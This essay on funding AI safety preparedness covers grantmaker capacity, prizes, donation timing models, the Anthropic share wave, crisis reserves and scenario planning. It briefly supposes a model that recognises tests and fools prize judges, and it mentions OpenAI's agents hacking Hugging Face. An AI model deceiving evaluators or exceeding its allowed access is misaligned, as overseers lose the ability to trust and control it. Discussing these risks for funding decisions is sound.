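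A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers do this work worldwide. The estimate is widely repeated, but the grantmaker spent twenty minutes on it and had low confidence in the result. Adding programme leaders and advisers raises it to between 70 and 90. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest of who funds the field, lists roughly 110 staff at eleven funders, about 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. The bulletin counts staff more broadly, so its figure is compatible with the estimate.

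Whether the small number of grantmakers is too small depends on how many more good projects would go ahead if someone had time to assess them. The best evidence comes from a Coefficient Giving team that tripled its staff in a year. Its grants also roughly tripled, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If money had been the main limit, the extra staff would have done more to improve the choice of grants than to increase their number. However, the team was judging its own work, and the results of most of those grants are years away.

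The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged the claim in a comment on the post. He named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the fund hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

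The post's author replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or its needs have changed since the last review. The author also expected new staff to spend much of their time designing projects and searching for founders, which takes far longer than judging applications. The staff shortage is therefore a convincing reason for not creating more organisations, but a weaker one for leaving known organisations short of money, since a month of a temporary evaluator's time costs very little compared with $10 million.

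A shortage of grantmakers also changes which grants look best. Suppose a $50,000 grant takes 20 hours to assess and does 20 units of good, while a $2 million grant takes 80 hours and does 200 units. The small grant does four times as much good per dollar, but the large one does two and a half times as much per hour of assessment. A funder that is short of staff time rather than money will sensibly choose the large grant, and new projects that need $50,000 will struggle to be considered.

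### Ways round the limit

The direct remedy is to hire more grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has hired some people straight from university who soon handled large sums, but hiring many more would require more experienced managers. Those managers would often come from research or policy groups that are also short of senior people.

Regranting avoids some of this by giving money to people outside the funder and letting them choose the recipients. According to the funder bulletin, the regranting platform Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, with one member of staff. Its regrantors make independent decisions, sometimes within days, and they know people whom a large foundation would never meet. They are also more likely to fund their friends, and nobody checks their choices as closely. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000, so placing $1 billion at that size would take nearly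 40,000 grants.

Small grants may still be the best way to create organisations that can use large ones later. In 2026, EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and launched the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The new one has a full-time team and explicitly aims to increase how much funding the field can use. EA Funds argues that the field trains many people but does little to help them found organisations, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens.

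The fund's typical grant will be below $150,000, and it expects most grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. It started with about $1 million, enough for roughly seven grants of $150,000 or forty of $25,000. That is very little money for addressing a shortage of organisations, but large organisations have grown from small grants before. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around a hundred. The growth took years, which is a reason to make such grants well before the large sums arrive.

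Larger funders are also looking for founders. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited people to start ambitious AI safety projects on problems that "no one owns". *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) suggests going further by copying venture studios, firms that develop an idea for a company and then recruit a team to run it. One such firm invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The essay concedes that founders would still be scarce, as would managers able to oversee a whole subfield. It also proposes using a foundation's wealth as a guarantee, for example by promising to cover an insurer's catastrophic losses from AI. A guarantee can use billions of dollars with few staff, but it may make the insured companies less careful.

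With **pull funding**, the funder pays for a result instead of choosing who should try to achieve it. In a prize, the funder sets a target and pays whoever reaches it. In an advance market commitment, the funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets set standards. Donors committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The funder doesn't have to assess every applicant's plan, and private investors can pay for the attempts in return for a share of the winnings.

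It is hard to specify the result that a prize should reward. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved its predictions of film ratings by 10 per cent. The result was easy to check because Netflix could compare the entries with ratings it had kept secret. A prize for software with a mathematical proof of some safety property might work equally well. A prize for "an aligned model" would not, because a model that recognises tests could fool the judges. Vague rules also cause problems. In one XPRIZE competition, the organisers added rules partway through and then withheld the grand prize from teams that had met the published targets, because the judges weren't satisfied.

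Pull funding, which pays for results, shifts much of the expert work from judging applicants to writing the rules. A funder could test draft rules by setting aside 5 to 10 per cent of the prize for people who show how entrants could cheat. Prizes for ideas are cheaper and safer to try. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell ran two that cost about $100,000 each and attracted 150 and 49 good submissions.

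Funders can also spend money on computing power for alignment research without hiring many people. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss paying for AI systems to do the work themselves during a period of very rapid AI progress. This could greatly increase the amount of money alignment research can use, since a funder can buy a large amount of AI work quickly. People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and trusting an AI system's answers is especially dangerous in alignment research.

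### Media and politics as outlets for large sums

Some campaigners argue that research can't use billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. They would spend the money on films, advertising and elections, where the staff and companies already exist. A major studio film can cost $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion. These industries can use sums of that size this year, while a new research institute might need five years to grow large enough to do so.

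The campaigners are right that such spending needs little new capacity, though audiences and voters still limit what it achieves. Their favourite example, the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*, reached 100 million households largely because Netflix promoted it to subscribers. A large production budget doesn't guarantee that kind of promotion. Current media grants are also far smaller than the plan requires. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes one from a group close to the AI safety movement. Readers may also trust coverage less when they learn that someone with a stake in the subject paid for it.

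Even a political group with plenty of money can run short of good ways to spend it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation, started with more than $100 million behind it but had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. It also provoked opposition from AI company employees, who gave money to rival groups, and OpenAI staff objected so strongly that the company's president withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The head of GiveDirectly, who previously ran the petition site Change.org, saw the same pattern over two decades of campaigns, in which ambitious spending often led the other side to organise and raise more.

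*The Absorption Problem* objects more broadly to putting money wherever it is easiest to spend, because ease of spending doesn't measure value. A museum endowment, for example, can absorb any sum because donors ask so little of it. In the worked example, money moved out of international engagement earns 0.22 per unit elsewhere. If advertising earned 0.05, it should get nothing, even if it could absorb a thousand times the budget. The campaigners need to show that politics is a better use of money than the best alternative that can still absorb more, and this doesn't follow from research having no room for more funding.

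Fast growth can also lower quality. When the pandemic began in 2020, GiveDirectly increased its deliveries from $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families quickly, but many staff burned out, and the organisation took risks that its head would not take again. The essay cites an estimate that between 50 and 90 per cent of programmes lose much of their measured effect as they expand. A safety group that grew sixfold in a year could have similar problems, and its mistakes would be harder to notice than a missing cash payment.

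Rapid growth may also concentrate power. According to the funder bulletin's forecast, Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of the money that the bulletin's eleven funders give in 2026. Researchers who depend on a single funder have a reason to choose topics it likes and to withhold criticism. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), the political theorist Rob Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as the use of private wealth for public influence, and argues that the danger grows when donors try to change public policy. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, sees such philanthropy as closer to ordinary charity on a larger scale, and notes that donors can help people whom voters and markets neglect.

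Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow his organisation's advice, which would make research funding less concentrated than it is now. Reich's worry applies more strongly to the campaigners' plan, because a few donors spending billions on elections would have power over far more than a research field. Political spending has to be justified by what a particular campaign could achieve.

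### Setting a ceiling and raising it

A funder can roughly estimate the most money an activity can use by asking organisations for two plans, one at their current size and one at double. The extra money is probably usable if the larger plan names the people the organisation would hire and the work they would do, but probably not if it only doubles every line. Other funders' programmes are also a useful comparison. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. A funder planning to put $100 million into the same subject next year should ask what limited Astralis to about $10 million.

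Where a shortage limits how much money a valuable activity can use, the funder should pay for whatever is scarce. In alignment research, that may mean salaries for senior people who can supervise others. In governance, it may mean seed money for a new drafting group. If a government is the obstacle, the funder should put most of the money elsewhere until ministers become interested.

The funder then needs to revise the ceiling every year, because a growing field can use more money. In the example, a ceiling of 15 lets international engagement grow by 75 per cent, from 20 to 35. If the field grew by 75 per cent again, the funder could give 41 the following year, almost all of the original 44. If it grew by 30 per cent, which most managers would find fast enough, the funder could give about 25. A backlog of good proposals is a reason to raise the ceiling sooner, and unfilled jobs and unspent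 grants are reasons to wait.

Ceilings can also fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, since many donors' fortunes depend on them. Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund, and people who had left their jobs to start AI safety projects had to compete for much less money. A funder that pays for growth should therefore tell grantees how long its support will last, and favour capacity that survives a smaller budget, such as trained people and published methods, over large permanent payrolls.

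## Spending now, spending later and holding a reserve

The splits so far cover a single year. A foundation can also save money, so it has to compare spending a dollar on alignment research this year with spending that dollar, plus any returns, on alignment research in 2028.

Whether to spend now or later depends on investment returns and on when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrives. It also depends on how much of the work people have to do in sequence, what other funders will spend, and how fast AI makes research cheaper.

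### What a year's delay costs

Suppose others spend S₁ on an activity this year and S₂ next year, and returns are logarithmic within each year. A dollar spent now does w/S₁ of good, where w is the activity's weight. A dollar invested for a year grows to g dollars and does g × w/S₂ of good, provided money can still make a difference by then. If p is the chance that it can, waiting is better only when g × p exceeds S₂/S₁. With a 5 per cent return and a 90 per cent chance, g × p is 0.945, so the funder should wait only if it expects others to cut their spending by more than 5.5 per cent.

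People disagree widely about g, the return on invested money. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, leaves investment returns out of the main model and explains to a reader that a normal return of about 5 per cent a year after inflation would barely change it. The reader thinks 50 to 100 per cent a year is reasonable, given the record of funds that bet on AI. Dickens answers that everyone else can see that record too, and that shares which do unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill makes a case for total gains of ten to a hundred times, on the grounds that the market has not priced in transformative AI. That may be true, but a funder who relies on it is using money meant for AI preparedness to bet against the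 market.

The chance p depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

Dickens offers a way to turn such a disagreement into a budget. Someone who knew that money would stop mattering in five years could give away a fifth of it each year, or a tenth if they knew it would take ten years. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely can apply each rule to half the money, giving 15 per cent of the total a year for five years and 5 per cent a year for the next five. In the model, when the possible dates are spread around a median of seven years, giving starts at about 20 per cent a year and then declines.

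The same method can be applied to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Suppose AI surpasses every human expert in either two years or fourteen. The fourteen-year figure is based on Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040. A 20 per cent chance of the early date means spending 16 per cent of the money in each of the next two years, and a 50 per cent chance raises that to 29 per cent. Two people with very different expectations for the next few years would therefore set spending rates that differ by less than a factor of two.

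For some work, more money later can't make up for a late start. If a safety standard needs a year of testing, a year of drafting and a year of trials with companies, tripling the budget won't get it done in one year. A funder who expects transformative AI in three years and waits a year to start will have no time left for the trials.

The prospect of cheaper research is a reason to spend later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A researcher who did only such tasks, and spent no time checking the results, could do 43 per cent more in October than in March. The real gain is probably smaller. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that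 serves models to users, and someone still has to choose the tasks. The AI also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, about what a senior safety researcher earns in a year.

Cheaper research also helps every other funder. If next year's money buys twice as much work for everyone, each dollar buys twice the work in a field that already has twice as much. Under logarithmic returns, these effects cancel, so a dollar does as much good next year as this year. Waiting is better when work from either year counts toward the same total and next year's work costs less, as with rerunning an old experiment on a new model.

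### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to combine most of these forces in one calculation in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, a single funder decides each year how much of its stock of money to turn into two other stocks, research and influence over AI developers.

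- Money grows through investment returns and new donors, at first by 20 per cent a year and eventually by 8.5 per cent.
- Research grows with annual spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending adds 23 per cent to the year's progress. About 3 per cent of the stock goes out of date each year.
- Influence grows with annual spending raised to the power 0.2, so doubling the spending adds 15 per cent. Half the stock fades in about 2.8 years, and new influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

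Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is in a given year, and an S-shaped curve converts preparedness into the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives that year. The best spending schedule has the highest chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a small discount for other catastrophes.

In an intermediate case, where the median arrival date for AGI is 2040 and safety is moderately hard, the best schedule is to spend about 12 per cent of the money a year until 2030, split roughly evenly between research and influence. In other cases the best rate ranges from about 5 to 35 per cent, and it is highest when AGI comes soon and safety is hard. The best schedule does about 15 per cent better in the intermediate case than spending a constant 4 per cent a year. In most cases, it does 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the investment returns.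 Donors at the time were spending 3 per cent at most.

These inputs are now out of date. Cook estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had $32.3 billion, and assumed that $4 billion of it was for AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Cook also spent as little as five minutes on some of the inputs.

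About a month after publication, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best constant rate fell to 4–6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8 per cent before and 6 per cent after. Adopting 12 per cent as a target would therefore be a mistake. The finding that donors were spending too slowly is more reliable, because it still held when the inputs varied.

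A more basic problem is that the model assumes one funder controls the whole budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to guess what the others will do and how they will react, which makes the calculation a game theory problem. Cook argued that AI safety donors share a goal, so treating them as one funder is close enough. That was reasonable in 2022, when most of the money came from two fortunes, but it is much less reasonable now that thousands of employees of a single AI company may become donors.

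### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considers when to give in light of what other donors will do. In December 2025, Anthropic was reportedly considering selling shares to the public, and many of its employees cared about the same causes as Kaufman. If others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and returns are logarithmic, a donor with $200,000 does 73 per cent more good by giving it all this year than by splitting it evenly between the two years. Giving it all this year does about nine times as much good as giving it all next year.

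The argument assumes that returns diminish separately within each year. If the charity could use money equally well at any time, only the total would matter, and it would get $11.2 million in every case. But organisations take time to grow, and early money can prepare them to use more later. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports, for example, that GiveDirectly spent part of 2026 arranging a larger supply of mobile phones, which poor families need to receive its payments. Kaufman also acted on the argument, giving 80 per cent instead of the usual 50 per cent, and in May 2026 published *Donating 80% while it still counts* (recorded by the EA Forum Podcast, 2026).

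Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, each with its own timetable. The table values all three at the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has announced no timetable |
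| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days before selling |
| The seven founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | The founders must wait up to 365 days for most of their shares, and can withdraw the pledges |

The values move with the share price, which closed at $97 on the first day and below $88 two trading days later. By 4 December it was about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

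Kaufman was right that a very large sum was coming, but a year later most of it still can't be given away. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring. Some will then put them in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. Other donors probably still have time, perhaps a year or more, to give before most of this money arrives.

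How soon a donor should spend depends on the activity. Much of the money from Anthropic's employees will go to global health and other causes, and Transformer expects the part that goes to AI to favour model testing, alignment research and pragmatic governance work over groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development. A donor should hurry to fund work that these employees are likely to support later. Work they will probably avoid is less urgent, because it will be just as short of money next year. The same is true of organisations that turn such money down. METR, which tests AI models, accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives.

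Some large donors are considering investing their money now and spending it during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply from Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might spend only 5 per cent of their philanthropic money before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure for the same period is 30–50 per cent, or roughly 9 to 15 per cent a year.

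Carol N's best argument is that other future donors already own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor holds AI shares instead and they rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will grow to $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share will be 1 per cent. In the formula, a rise in AI shares increases both g and S₂, which removes most of the benefit of waiting.

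The two sides also disagree about what the money is for. Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so influencing which one people get could matter more than preventing extinction. That is a reason to save, because it may be clearer during the intelligence explosion how to influence the outcome. A reader in the discussion quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by then humanity will either have lost already or have plenty of funding. For a funder trying to lower the risk of catastrophe, Mowshowitz and Manifund have the stronger case, since money that arrives after the most dangerous period cannot reduce its risks.

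### Early safety work inside an AI company

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies timing over a much shorter period, with computing power instead of money. It models an AI company from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research (making models stronger), 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. A regulator can move computing power into safety research, but it cannot reduce the value of customers' services over that period by more than 11.5 per cent or delay any capability by more than a year.

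The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety knowledge, S, the company has built up. Safety knowledge multiplies the danger by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves all the danger still to come. If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 per cent.

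Early knowledge protects more because more of the danger is still to come. A discovery that halves the danger from the first day lowers H to 0.69 and the probability of catastrophe to 50 per cent. If the same discovery comes when the AI is halfway to its final capability, a quarter of the danger has already passed, so H falls only to 0.87 and the probability to 58 per cent. Customers also lose less when safety work is done early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

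If safety's share of computing is held constant, the regulator can raise it to 14.8 per cent by taking as much as it can from customers, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing in safety and drops to 5 per cent by the halfway point. It lowers the probability to 51 per cent while taking the same amount from customers and delaying no capability. Better timing therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 24-point reduction.

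Gan describes these numbers as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judges that a safety regime could cut it to 40 per cent. Gan interprets that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. The same approach gives 14 per cent if the starting figure is 25 per cent instead. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that a regulator can enforce the split.

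The most doubtful assumption for timing is that stronger models make capability research ten times as fast but make safety research no more productive. Gan calculates that safety productivity would have to more than triple over the period before the best schedule could move safety work later relative to customer use, and even that might not be enough. The generous reading of OpenAI's figures, a gain of 43 per cent in seven months, would compound to about 2.5 times in 18 months. This is below the threefold threshold, so it supports starting safety work early, but not by a wide margin.

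When capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing, slowing that research hurts customers less than taking computing from them would, for the same reduction in danger. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work.

A foundation can't redirect a company's chips, but it can fund safety research that is ready before such a period begins. By Gan's logic, that research would provide protection throughout the period.

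### Which of the five activities can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't leave every challenge to future AI systems, because some challenges arise early and some opportunities close early. Only some of the work in each of the five activities has to be done early for these reasons.

In economic transition work, the labour-market survey loses the most from delay. A survey begun in 2029 cannot observe how employers were hiring in 2026, so if jobs have disappeared by then, it will have no baseline for measuring the change. A wage insurance scheme should also be designed early, because a ministry needs time to learn to run it. The payments, which make up nearly all of the cost, can wait until people lose their jobs. A funder should also check what others have started, since Canelakes reports that Anthropic has committed $200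 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market.

In alignment research, money for training supervisors and developing new ideas should go out early, because both take years and later steps depend on them. Large batches of routine experiments can wait for cheaper AI agents, unless the results would change what researchers do next. A funder could keep a computing budget for later while paying this year for the people who will direct its use.

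Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence has a half-life of 2.8 years. If so, less than a quarter of the goodwill a group builds in 2026 will be left in 2032. A good draft of an incident-reporting law stays useful much longer, though someone has to update it as the technology changes. For governance work, this favours paying a small drafting team continuously and holding the larger sums until a legislature is close to a decision, then spending them on public education or, where the law allows it, lobbying.

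International engagement also needs an early start, in this case because officials and scientists build trust over repeated meetings, and a funder can't compress ten years of meetings into one year. The annual cost is low, so it makes sense to fund a dialogue steadily and promise support for several years. Saving for one large push would achieve less, because governments, not the funder, decide when to negotiate.

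Scenario planning goes out of date fastest. An exercise built around the models of 2026 may teach officials little in 2028, and by then many of them will have changed jobs. A funder should therefore spread this money evenly over the years instead of buying a large batch now. AI will probably make the exercises cheaper to write, but officials will still have to set aside two hours for each one.

Some funders may also want to wait in order to learn which activity works best. That can justify a delay if someone is collecting the information in the meantime.

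### How much to hold for a crisis

A reserve is money that a funder keeps for an event whose date it can't predict, such as a serious AI accident, a sudden wave of job losses or an offer of talks. Holding one makes sense if a dollar would do much more good after the event than it does today.

The funder with a budget of 100 can use the equal-marginal rule here too. When it spends everything, its last unit earns 0.24. Suppose a crisis would open up work with a weight of 20, on which others would spend only 10 at first, so the first unit from the reserve would earn 20/10 = 2. If no crisis comes, the funder spends the reserve the following year, when each unit does only part of the good it would have done now. If q is the chance of a crisis and k is the fraction of value that unspent money keeps, the best reserve R satisfies:

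85/(360 − R) = q × 20/(10 + R) + (1 − q) × k × 0.24

The left side is the return on the last unit spent now, and the right side is the expected return on the last unit held in reserve.

| Chance of a crisis within the year | Best reserve if unspent money keeps half its value | Best reserve if it keeps nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 | 23 |
| 25 per cent | 21 | 38 |

The right size for a reserve depends as much on how quickly unspent money loses value as on the chance of a crisis. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years should assume that this loss is fast and so hold less, even though they may also think a crisis is more likely.

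How other funders respond matters even more. If they would spend 50 on the crisis instead of 10, the best reserve falls from 38 to 10 in the most favourable case and to zero in the other three. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that others often respond. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for its own extra monitoring, and the US and Chinese governments used public money to set up their incident channel.

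A funder may also find the money hard to use. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive, and assumed that donors could spend only about a tenth of their money in the six months after it. They expected poor returns on that spending, because panic would waste effort and only a few researchers inside the companies would have access to the systems that mattered. In their model, the warning and the late spending still raised the measure of success by 36 per cent. But a reviewer found that the modelled value of late spending depended on the unit used to measure money, so that figure deserves little weight.

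These points favour a reserve of perhaps 5 to 10 per cent for most funders. A larger reserve needs a specific plan, such as a wage insurance scheme that is ready to pay out once unemployment in certain occupations passes a set level. In governance and diplomacy, a small reserve could pay experts to work full time for a few months while ministers are paying attention. Basic alignment research can't respond within a few months, so there is little reason to hold a reserve for it.

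The reserve shouldn't be in AI shares, because some of the crises it is meant for would make them fall. When Chen asked people in the field how likely an 80 per cent crash is within two years, one answered that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent and that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that money might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. That is some comfort for funders who worry mainly about catastrophe, but grantees would still have salaries to pay after their other donors had lost their fortunes. Cash or short-term government bonds would earn less in most years but hold their value in a crash.

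The funder should also decide in advance what counts as a crisis, who can release the money and when the unused part goes back into the ordinary budget. Otherwise, it may spend the first weeks arguing about whether the event qualifies, as the officials in the European exercises did.

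## Paying for information before committing the rest

Funders who wait learn only what other people happen to find out, but they can also pay to learn something specific. Scenario planning is valuable mostly as a way to do this, because it does little good directly but can change where the rest of the money goes.

The **value of information** is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Health economists use it to decide whether another trial is worth paying for, and the method also works for a preparedness budget.

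### A choice between two programmes

In this invented example, a funder must put its whole budget into one of two programmes. Programme A pays for monitoring AI agents, which does the most good if advanced AI comes soon. Programme B trains new researchers, which does the most good if advanced AI comes late. The funder thinks the two timings are equally likely.

| | Good done if AI comes soon | Good done if AI comes late | Expected good |
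|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Programme B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

1. If the funder chooses at once, it picks A and expects 6.
2. If it could know the future for certain, it would pick A half the time and get 10, and pick B half the time and get 8. It would expect 9, so perfect information is worth 3.
3. A real study makes mistakes. Suppose its answer is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever future is coming. After the answer "soon", A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and B is worth 4, so the funder picks A. After "late", A is worth 3.6 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7, so it picks B. Each answer is equally likely, so the funder expects (8.4 + 7)/2 = 7.7.

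The study therefore adds 1.7. If returns are proportional to spending, a funder who spends a fraction f of the budget on the study gets (1 − f) × 7.7 from the rest. This equals 6 when f is about 0.22, so the study is worth up to about 22 per cent of the budget. Perfect information would be worth up to a third of the budget, so no study of this question could be worth more. Health systems also use the value of perfect information as an upper limit on research spending, according to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*.

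Economists have done this calculation for social programmes too. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compared programmes for young offenders in 10,000 simulations. For each simulation, it measured how much better the best programme did than the one that did best on average. The gap averaged €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who were eligible. That figure depends on valuing a year without crime at €71,700, and a preparedness funder would also have to put a monetary value on its own goal.

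The 22 per cent is an upper limit on spending on studies. If the study costs 2 per cent of the budget, the funder ends up with about 7.5 and has no reason to spend the other 20 per cent on more studies.

### A study that cannot change the choice

The gain of 1.7 comes entirely from cases where the answer is "late" and the funder switches from A to B. The study would be worth nothing if no answer would make the funder switch.

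Suppose the funder is initially 90 per cent sure that advanced AI will come soon. If the answer from the same study is "late", the funder should still put the chance of "soon" at 69 per cent. A is then worth 7.5 and B only 4.5, so the funder picks A whatever the answer, even though "late" would change its beliefs a good deal.

With these payoffs, the study is useful only to funders who start between about 18 and 77 per cent sure of "soon", and it is worth much less near the ends of that range. A funder who starts at 20 per cent should pay at most 2 per cent of its budget for the study. Erdil's forecast for 2029 is near the bottom of the range and Kokotajlo's is much higher, so people who disagree about timelines should also set different budgets for studying them.

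A study can also be too inaccurate to matter. In the example, a funder who starts at even odds should ignore any study that is right less than about 54 per cent of the time.

### How planners build and use scenarios

Planners often begin by choosing two forces that are both important and uncertain. For AI, these might be how soon systems can do most human work and whether the leading governments cooperate. Using the two forces as axes gives four futures, including combinations that people tend to overlook, such as slow progress with bitter rivalry. Choosing the axes is probably the most important step, because any force left off them may end up the same in all four futures.

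Writers then turn each future into a narrative of how the world gets there. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), which draws lessons from a workshop on governing AI, recommends giving participants roles, objectives and detailed constraints. The organisers found that this reduced unproductive "what if" debates and led to more specific proposals.

A foundation could compare its five proposals using the one-day workshop described in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). American transport agencies wanted to choose among investments such as ports, highways and rail lines for the next 30 years. The organisers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of backgrounds in every group. The experts read about their scenario beforehand, watched a video set in it and discussed what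 the region would need. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Finally, the groups compared votes to find the investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

A tabletop exercise tests people as well as plans, because participants have to make decisions as the story unfolds. Planners may also choose signposts, which are early signs of which future is arriving. The LessWrong post *Scenario planning* argues that much of the usefulness of scenario planning depends on choosing signposts well, so that people can recognise which scenario they are in and act quickly. For example, a funder might watch hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI and decide in advance how large a fall would release money for wage insurance.

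### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The best-known evidence for scenario planning is a handful of success stories. Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method popular with other companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario called "Brave New World" led managers at the delivery company UPS to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. Companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that misled them, so these stories don't show how often the method works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most writers on the method assert that it works but rarely offer solid evidence.

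Phadnis and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether scenarios change experts' judgement at all. In one workshop, 71 per cent of judgements about particular investments changed after the experts had worked through a single scenario. But their average confidence was almost the same after they had seen all the scenarios as before they had seen any (81 per cent both times), even though scenarios are supposed to cure overconfidence.

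The most useful result for a funder comes from another workshop, where experts chose between committing to specific projects and investing more flexibly. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent after they considered several scenarios. The workshops had no control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had a similar effect. Nobody checked whether the new choices turned out better, which would take many years for 30-year investments.

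Organisations can also analyse scenarios without using the results. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that analysed climate scenarios for their public reports. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment or strategy.

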